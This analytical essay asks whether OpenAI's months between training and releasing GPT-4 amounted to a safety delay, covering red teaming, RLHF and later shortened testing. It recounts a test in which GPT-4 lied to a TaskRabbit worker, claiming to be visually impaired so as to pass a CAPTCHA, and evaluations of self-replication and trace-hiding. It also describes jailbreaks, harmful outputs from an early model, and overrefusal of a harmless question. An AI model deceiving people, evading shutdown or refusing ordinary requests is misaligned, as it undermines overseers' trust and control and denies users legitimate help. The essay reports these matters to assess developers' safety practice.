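# OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 as a precedent for restraint by AI developers

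## What OpenAI did between August 2022 and March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a large language model, in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", by which it meant making the model more truthful, easier to steer and more likely to refuse harmful requests. People often cite the time between training and release as proof that a leading AI developer will hold back a finished model for safety.

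How strong a precedent for restraint GPT-4 sets depends on the release delay, which is the time a developer waits after it could have released a model. This delay can be much shorter than the gap between training and release, because a newly trained model usually needs more work before anyone would want to use it. So it matters what OpenAI did between August 2022 and March 2023.

### How OpenAI trains and tests a model

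OpenAI trains its GPT models in two stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. The resulting model knows a lot but is awkward to use, because a person has to phrase a prompt carefully to get an answer at all. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's main method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was about the same before and after RLHF. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 after August 2022 therefore seems to have changed the model's behavior much more than its knowledge.

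Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, described about six months of fine-tuning after pre-training to make the model both safer and easier to use, as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*. This makes it hard to count all six months as restraint, because a company with no interest in safety would also have spent some of that time making the model easier to use.

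Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a model behave harmfully, so that the developer can find faults before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how testers got past the defences against sexual images in DALL-E, the company's image generator, by using "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

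A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model, is the fullest record of the months before launch, but it is the company's account of its own conduct.

### Dates and versions

- August 2022: GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts to test it.
- Late November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot running on the older GPT-3.5.
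- 10 March 2023: OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on the version of GPT-4 that it is about to launch.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, through a waitlist, to developers. It keeps back image input, which it is still preparing with a single partner.

About seven months passed between August 2022 and GPT-4's release in mid-March 2023, though accounts of how long the safety work took vary from six to eight months. Microsoft's Bing had been using a version of the model since February. The last two dates on the list are only four days apart, but OpenAI had tested several similar versions before then.

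OpenAI compares two versions of GPT-4 throughout the card. GPT-4-early had enough post-training to follow instructions but minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public, had further post-training for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI left out the raw pre-trained model because the testers had trouble using it.

GPT-4-early existed very soon after training ended. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), Nathan Labenz recalls getting access as a customer in August 2022, with an email encouraging him to explore new features and products. Within hours he was using it in place of a search engine. So at least one customer badly wanted the model seven months before OpenAI sold it.

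### The expert red team

OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to GPT-4-early and to later versions whose safeguards were still in development. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education, healthcare, economics, disinformation and AI alignment. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For fifty people, that adds up to 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about one person's working year, which is not much testing for a product so widely used.

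Testers assessing weapons risks put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 cut research time, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It could also suggest vulnerable public targets and critique a user's plan for acquiring materials. But its longer answers contained more errors, and OpenAI reported that the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

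The experience of one tester, Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, seems to conflict with that last point. According to Murgia, White used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, which may explain the difference.

GPT-4 could explain security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It wrote realistic phishing emails when a tester supplied background on the target. OpenAI concluded that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about 10 hours testing, mostly on a "non-safety" version, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried ...*, that she "didn't think it was that scary."

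OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model. According to Sifted, Paul Röttger, a researcher on online hate, tried prompts such as a request for an Al Qaeda recruitment message, reported the harmful outputs, and tested again after OpenAI had worked on the faults. Lauren Kahn and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the period, and many of the people Murgia spoke to called the assessment rigorous.

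Some testers were critical. Roya Pakzad, who tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi, found stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions, and found that the model invented more names and events in Farsi than in English. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing needs to go further. OpenAI conceded that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced which risks they looked for.

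### The autonomous replication test

One test examined the more distant danger that a model might copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The researchers investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They tried it on component tasks such as phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

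ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. But it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the final version. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for ARC to do either.

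Later work suggests that the second gap was real, and that the model ARC tested before launch was weaker than the one the public received. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4-early and the release version on the same 12 tasks, and the release version completed a few more. They suggest that fine-tuning may have raised dangerous capabilities unintentionally, though the release version could also take in longer texts, which may account for part of the gain. Both versions managed only the easier tasks and were far from being able to replicate on their own, so the release did no harm in this respect.

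The test became famous for one episode, in which GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it was a visually impaired person who needed help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller and less dramatic version. The instructions had told the model to hire a human to solve the CAPTCHA. A researcher did all the clicking and typing, and at one point replaced the model's reasoning with a hint to go back to the worker, but the model generated the lie itself. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the last solution, and the researcher ended the run.

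### How OpenAI changed the model's behaviour

OpenAI applied its earliest safeguard during pre-training, before August 2022. It used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and word lists to find inappropriate erotic documents in the training data, and removed them.

RLHF followed pre-training. Human trainers first write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. They then rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI uses these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly the average trainer would rate an output. Finally, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model towards higher scores. If OpenAI instructs the trainers to favour refusals of certain requests, the model learns to refuse them.

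Where those instructions were vague, the model still behaved badly on some prompts, and it also learned to refuse too many requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 declined to help with "illegal or harmful products".

OpenAI's remedy was a rule-based reward model. This is GPT-4 itself, working as a classifier: it receives an answer, usually with the prompt that led to it, and a rubric written by humans. One example rubric has four categories:

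- (A) a refusal in the style OpenAI wants
- (B) a refusal in the wrong style, for instance an evasive one
- (C) an answer with disallowed content
- (D) a safe answer that does not refuse

In training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. It added this reward, with a weight, to the score from the ordinary reward model. To help GPT-4 tell the two kinds of prompt apart, OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical permitted ones, and trained GPT-4 to answer those. The later model suggested that the smoker try duty-free shops and included a health warning.

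Two further methods dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. To reduce false claims about the world, OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and used them to help train the reward model. To reduce invented details absent from a text the user had supplied, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the pairs of worse and better answers as training data. The first method relied on ChatGPT being in public use, so part of the safety work on GPT-4 depended on OpenAI releasing another product in the meantime.

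### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published these results for the launch version:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to requests for disallowed content | 82% fewer | GPT-3.5 |
| Answers to sensitive requests (such as medical advice) that comply with OpenAI's policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments | 0.73% | 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
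| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding claims absent from a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | About 60% | About 30% for an earlier version |

These figures are all OpenAI's own, and several come from internal tests that outsiders could not repeat. The choice of baseline matters more for judging the delay, because five of the six rows compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and so mix the effect of the safety work with the effect of better pre-training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Jeremy Kahn that the model's greater size and larger training data seemed to explain part of its accuracy. Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch would have isolated the improvement made during the delay, but for harmful content the card offers only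 paired examples, which OpenAI says it picked by hand. The TruthfulQA row comes closest to isolating it, because the technical report shows the pre-trained GPT-4 only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5, with the large gain arriving after RLHF.

Post-training also made the model's confidence less reliable. Before post-training, its confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, with an average gap of 0.007 on a set of exam questions. Afterwards the gap was 0.074, about ten times as large.

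The GPT-4 System Card calls the safeguards limited and "brittle in some cases". It includes working "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the model's training. One of the most effective simply used the system message, the field in which a developer sets the model's role, to give the model the views of a misogynist.

### Nathan Labenz's account

Labenz, who co-founded the video company Waymark, asked to join the red team after previewing GPT-4 as a customer. By his own account, he then tested the model unpaid for two months at 80 hours a week, which would come to over 600 hours.

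Labenz thought the project "wasn't up to par". He counted about 30 participants, half of them engaged. Most had little skill at prompting and so underestimated the model. OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. GPT-4-early would do anything he asked. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it proposed assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in his time on the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse all unsafe requests, but this version did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

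Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the good would far outweigh the bad. But he also said that the company did not have the model under control and might find its successor too dangerous to release. Dissatisfied with the response, he took his concerns to an OpenAI board member, who had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. OpenAI then removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders.

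This is one man's recollection, written a year later in the days after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and it covers only the first part of the interval. His estimate of 30 testers is compatible with OpenAI's total of more than 50 if others joined after he left, and the testers who praised the process to Murgia had seen later versions. When ChatGPT appeared, Labenz found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested, and by the time he wrote he gave OpenAI "a ton of credit". Taken with the card, his account suggests that the safeguards were poor in the autumn of 2022 and much better by March, which is some evidence that the extra months helped. But the safeguards still had gaps, and his original prompt for writing targeted phishing messages kept working in every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023.

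Labenz had also asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release, and the company would not tell him. When OpenAI released GPT-4, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Jeremy Kahn that the company had judged the safeguards and monitoring to be good enough. "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" he said, without naming any threshold that it had passed.

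## Whether the interval was a voluntary pause

Since GPT-4's launch, OpenAI has presented the months before its release as a safety measure. On the model's product page, OpenAI (2023) wrote, "We spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned." In a statement on AI safety that April, the company said it had spent more than six months on this work after training ended.

Altman cited the delay when critics asked OpenAI to slow down. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. At an MIT event in April, Altman said he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had taken more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it. He told a US Senate subcommittee much the same in May, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans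 to start in the next six months.

Only the remark about GPT-5 addressed the letter's request that developers stop training stronger models. OpenAI had delayed releasing GPT-4 after training it, and a developer can keep working on its next model during such a delay.

### Six months or eight

OpenAI has given two figures for how long it spent on safety work before launching GPT-4. The first version of "GPT-4 Technical Report", dated 15 March 2023, gives "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". In a later copy of the system card, OpenAI changed "eight" to "six" and added a footnote explaining that some safety work had begun before then, such as tests on earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

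Neither the six-month nor the eight-month figure matches the calendar exactly. OpenAI says it began preparing for release in early August, a little over seven months before the launch. Eight months before the launch was mid-July, when training had not yet ended, which fits the footnote about earlier checkpoints. Six months before was mid-September. The launch post already said six months when the technical report said eight, so the later edit may only have made the two agree.

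I see no sign of deception in this, and a difference of a month or two matters little. The word "iteration" matters more, because it could cover almost any work on a product. Both figures measure how long OpenAI worked on the model, not how long it waited after it could have released it.

### How much of the interval was delay

If a company with no interest in safety would have needed five months to turn the pre-trained GPT-4 into something it could sell, the release delay was about two months of the seven-month interval. If OpenAI could have sold GPT-4-early in August 2022, the delay was nearly the whole seven months.

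The best evidence for a long delay is that customers such as Labenz already found GPT-4-early useful in August 2022. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 by mid-November. If so, the company could perhaps have released it before Christmas.

But according to the same newspaper report, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, so the March release was close to the original schedule. OpenAI may have built extra time for safety into that schedule, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

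The development record also suggests that OpenAI held back a finished model for less than half a year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on feedback from ChatGPT's users, so the version it released in March could not have existed before December. OpenAI was still testing that version in the last week before the launch.

It is also unclear whether a less polished GPT-4 would have sold well. OpenAI asked people to choose between answers from GPT-4-launch and older models to 5,214 prompts from users of its products, without telling them which model wrote which answer. They preferred GPT-4-launch to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of the prompts, but to the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 61.1%. That is a modest lead for a model that had months of extra training in helpfulness. OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for GPT-4-early, which might have done worse.

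Much of the safety work also made commercial sense. Few businesses would want to be associated with a model that complied with harmful requests as readily as GPT-4-early did, so even a purely profit-seeking company would have trained it to refuse the worst requests before selling it. The months OpenAI spent on safety were therefore not entirely a sacrifice.

My guess is that the release delay was between a few weeks and about four months. The upper figure would be right if GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November, as reported, and everything OpenAI did afterwards was optional. The weak safeguards that Labenz found that autumn suggest that some of that work was necessary.

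### Acceleration risk and the forecasters

OpenAI said it spent months working on GPT-4 before launch partly to make the model safer. It wrote that "one of the reasons" was also what it called acceleration risk, the danger that a release speeds up a race among developers and lowers safety standards.

The concern about a race between developers in the GPT-4 system card is the strongest evidence that OpenAI meant to hold the model back. Companies ordinarily fix a product's faults before selling it, but a company worried about a race has a reason to wait even after the model is ready. OpenAI's charter, which the card quotes, goes further by committing the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, though GPT-4 was nowhere near triggering that commitment.

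OpenAI also tried to measure the risk. It asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how changing the timing of the release, its publicity or the way OpenAI made money from the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI partly addressed the question of publicity, saying it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch has limited effect when the public can easily try a new capability. This sounds like a reference to ChatGPT. It gave no reason for rejecting the further six-month delay. The closest it came was a general remark that the release balanced reducing risk against enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

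OpenAI may have had a good reason not to delay the release by half a year. The card omits how large a reduction the forecasters expected, and a small one might not have justified withholding a useful product for that long. OpenAI also called its forecasting methods "still experimental". A separate study for the company found that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries. Many other things can speed up AI development, from government innovation policy to scientists sharing know-how, and OpenAI controlled few of them.

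Still, this was the one point at which OpenAI had to choose between releasing GPT-4 and waiting to avoid speeding up the race, and it chose to release. OpenAI has not specified how much, if at all, concern about acceleration risk lengthened the interval. The exercise deserves some credit, because a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have published a forecast that counted against its own decision.

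### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the interval. According to Fortune, Altman announced it in a tweet with a link that let anyone sign up for free. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so OpenAI was still keeping its best model from the public. But if OpenAI was waiting in order to avoid starting a race, releasing ChatGPT largely defeated that purpose.

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot on the older model in about two weeks. Some executives feared that a rival would launch one before GPT-4 was out. They also wanted feedback that would help improve GPT-4. So competition was already shaping OpenAI's releases during the months that the company later described as time for safety.

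In OpenAI's defence, GPT-3.5 was already available to its business customers, and the company presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview. Hardly anyone predicted how popular it would be. The launch shows that one company achieves little by withholding a strong model while it releases a weaker one in a more attractive form, but I don't think it shows that OpenAI's concern about acceleration was insincere.

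### Bing and the test in India

GPT-4 reached the public before its official launch in March 2023. On 7 February, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, though neither company confirmed this until the official launch five weeks later. Within days of the Bing launch, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them or said it loved them. The Wall Street Journal reported that June that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving so fast, because the chatbot might give inaccurate or bizarre answers without more training.

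In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Microsoft wrote that it had red-teamed the model with OpenAI, and that its own experts had then tested the Bing application repeatedly before a limited preview. It released the chatbot in stages so that it could fix problems before more people had access. The safeguards it listed include a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, which Microsoft introduced after the strange replies had appeared.

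The paper also describes the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI review models. The companies agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model is first released or later used in products. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them, and had used them for GPT-4.

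GPT-4 had some use outside OpenAI before its release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said he had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had run small trials that included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

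Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran the trial, which was much smaller than a public launch. But it took place while OpenAI was still trying to make the model safe, and it bypassed the body that existed to check such releases. The Bing launch is stronger evidence against a pause because it gave a large audience access to GPT-4. The public waited about six months for GPT-4, counting from August to the start of the Bing preview.

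OpenAI's warning suggests that some people there wanted to wait longer. But OpenAI had given its partner access to the model and could not or would not stop the partner from using it. A developer's decision to wait has less effect if another company can release the same model.

Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the companies' word, and former colleagues have questioned Altman's honesty. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, Sutskever wrote a memo listing what he saw as Altman's habitual faults, and the first item was "Lying". These accusations come from people who fell out with Altman and don't bear directly on GPT-4's dates, but they are a reason to give more weight to documents and outside testimony than to his assurances.

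### What the delay signalled

Whatever OpenAI's motives were, the delay might still have shown competitors and governments that the company would put safety first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of signals like this in October 2023, *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. Cheap talk is easy to fake, so a signal is more believable when it costs something. They describe four kinds:

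- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and would lose face by breaking it.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, for instance by building large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender commits to paying in the future, for instance through continued verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

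Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card as one signal of its commitment to safety. They thought the card served researchers well but did much less to persuade a wider audience, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had created a sense of urgency at the large technology companies, and some of them tried to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews. Google, for example, set up a fast track for approving products. This closely resembled the race that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Criticism of OpenAI over copyright, its data labellers' working conditions and jailbreaks further weakened the signal.

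Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Axios (2023) noted that the paper was one source of tension between the board and Altman before the board dismissed him that November. Her position may have biased her for or against the company, but the argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

I think the delay was an even weaker signal than the card. OpenAI had not promised in August 2022 to hold GPT-4 back, and the public did not know that the model existed, so releasing it early would not have embarrassed the company. Waiting cost OpenAI revenue, but outsiders could not estimate how much without knowing when the model was ready to sell.

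### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had sent a stronger signal by holding back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. By waiting, Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue, which they classed as an installment cost, and showed that it did not want to provoke the kind of haste that followed ChatGPT.

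Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose further internal testing over a release that could have made the company famous. A March 2023 statement by Anthropic dates the first version to the spring of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision. Amodei later said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and whether it wanted to be the company that started a race.

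The two cases look alike from outside but differ in what each company gave up. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a strong model by the summer of 2022, spent the following months testing it, and released it to customers on 14 March 2023. Anthropic had no other chatbot on the market, so by waiting it lost the chance to be first. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported, Amodei said the decision had meant giving up the company's lead in the consumer market. OpenAI took that lead with ChatGPT while it was still working on GPT-4.

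Anthropic's story also needs some caution, because most of it comes from Amodei, who has an interest in his company's reputation for safety, and because we don't know how close the early Claude was to being a product. Amodei did not claim a large benefit. Anthropic felt free to release its model once a competitor had started the race, and he estimated, in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, that "probably the world gained a few months".

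Claude's existence may have hastened ChatGPT's release. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022 and helped persuade its leaders to launch their own. If so, Anthropic's model contributed to the race even though it was not on sale. One critic of Anthropic suspected that a demonstration of Claude had inspired much of ChatGPT, but put the chance at only about 30%. A general fear of competitors might also have led OpenAI to the same decision.

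Anthropic still deserves some credit for waiting, since a public launch would have put far more pressure on competitors than a rumour did. But training a powerful model gives rivals a reason to hurry if they find out about it, even when the company keeps the model private.

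## Shorter testing and conditional promises after GPT-4

In the two years after GPT-4's release, more companies learned to build models of similar capability, and people inside OpenAI described safety tests lasting weeks or days. OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their safety policies to take into account what their competitors might do.

### Why competition shortens delays

A developer that holds back a finished model gives up the income it would have earned in the meantime. It also risks permanently losing customers to a rival that releases a similar model first. That risk is small when no rival has a comparable product and large when one is only weeks behind.

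The cost of delaying a release can depend heavily on how close a rival is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished model would earn its developer $10 million a month, and that the developer would lose customers worth $200 million if a rival launched first. If the developer is far ahead, the chance of a rival launching in a given month might be 2%, so waiting a month has an expected cost of $10 million plus 2% of $200 million, or $14 million. If a rival is close behind, the chance might be 50%, which raises the expected cost to $110 million.

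Suppose also that testing benefits the developer by preventing harm and scandal, but finds fewer faults each month. The first month is worth $150 million, the second $60 million, the third $30 million and the fourth $12 million. A developer that is far ahead will test for three months. A developer with a close rival will stop after one, even if it cares just as much about safety. If the developer and its rival could trust each other to keep testing, both could test for longer.

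OpenAI's position in 2022 was closer to the 2% case, at least for GPT-4. The model was stronger than anything on sale, and Anthropic was keeping Claude private. That autumn, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT, for which it expected competition, while taking months over GPT-4. GPT-4 also needed more work, so competition can't fully explain the difference.

By 2025 OpenAI was much closer to the 50% case. Meta, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models cost far less to develop, were all releasing competing models.

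### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. According to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal carried, OpenAI squeezed the framework's tests into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

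A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". His team had held dry runs in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders: if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a real safeguard, but a bad result would have changed only the version released, not the launch date.

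An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In a safety update on 21 May, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would need to introduce "additional time for safety testing before major launches".

The single week was also only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, well after the launch. Ten of them tried early versions still in development, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the two later phases. In the last phase they used the voice feature in OpenAI's iPhone app.

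OpenAI had not yet released that voice feature to the public. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* that the company had delayed it until the autumn because safety tests were still under way. The extra work increased how often GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker from their voice, from 83% of the time in an early version to 98% in the deployed version.

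After the hurried tests, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Its rules allowed it to release any model rated medium or below, so the ratings did not block the launch. But OpenAI did not publish the system card until 8 August, about three months after the launch, and outsiders could not check the details before then.

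### o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. OpenAI was about to release the newest of these, o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering.

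The newspaper used GPT-4 for comparison, which testers had six months to examine. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Someone involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought this was the time for more caution.

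Two of the complaints were about how OpenAI tested its models, which may matter more than how long it tested them. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks, such as work on biological weapons, to find out what a determined misuser could get from them. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints instead of the finished model.

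ARC's tests of GPT-4 had the same two weaknesses, even though people now cite those six months as the better standard.

OpenAI replied that automating some of its tests had made them more efficient, and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. There was no binding global standard for judging that claim.

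### How far testing times can be compared

The "six months" for GPT-4 and the "days" for o3 measure different things. The six months covered repeated rounds of testing and retraining on many versions of GPT-4, while the days seem to refer to evaluating a model close to release. If we count only the testing of a near-final model, GPT-4 might not look much better, since OpenAI was still testing the launch version four days before it came out.

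OpenAI published the dates of GPT-4o's outside red teaming, which allows a fairer comparison. Testers had a little over two months with GPT-4o before its launch, compared with roughly six or seven months with GPT-4. That is a large drop, but far smaller than the drop from six months to one week.

Later models may also need less testing. OpenAI's engineers had already built safeguards for GPT-4 that they could reuse, and testers knew better where to look for problems. In its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI wrote that progress in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less new training. A model that differs only slightly from its tested predecessor probably doesn't need another six months of testing.

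Automated tests save time too. The revised framework requires them for every model it covers, and sets scores that indicate when a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI adds "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, to check the automated results or to provide more evidence when its internal Safety Advisory Group wants it. Automated tests work well for known dangers, because engineers can turn a tester's discovery into a test that runs on every later model, but they help less with unknown ones. If experts needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, a few days of automated tests could miss something equally serious in a new kind of model.

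The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of effort. Most of GPT-4's outside experts did a few days' work spread over several months. A larger team could do as much in a week, but OpenAI would have less time to fix the problems the team found.

None of these comparisons measures the release delay, because outsiders would need to know when each model was ready. Developers seldom publish even the date training ended, though GPT-4 is an exception. The better evidence that testing declined comes from people who worked on the tests and found them less thorough than before. They were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but eight of them is a lot, and OpenAI's own preparedness team had said "Let's not do it again" about the GPT-4o launch.

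### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The revised Preparedness Framework sets two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches Critical if it could create an entirely new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

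OpenAI also wrote that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

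OpenAI's reason was that a careless release by another developer raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

The conditions limit what the clause permits. Two developers that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But if a third developer had hardly any safeguards, both could weaken theirs considerably and still be more protective. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the condition on overall risk.

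The clause covers safeguards and does not mention testing time or delay. It still weakens a reason to delay, since a company that needs fewer safeguards can release its model sooner. Fortune (2026) later reported that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, the higher threshold, for cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause development and deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

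Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Its recommendations for the industry include much stronger security against model theft.

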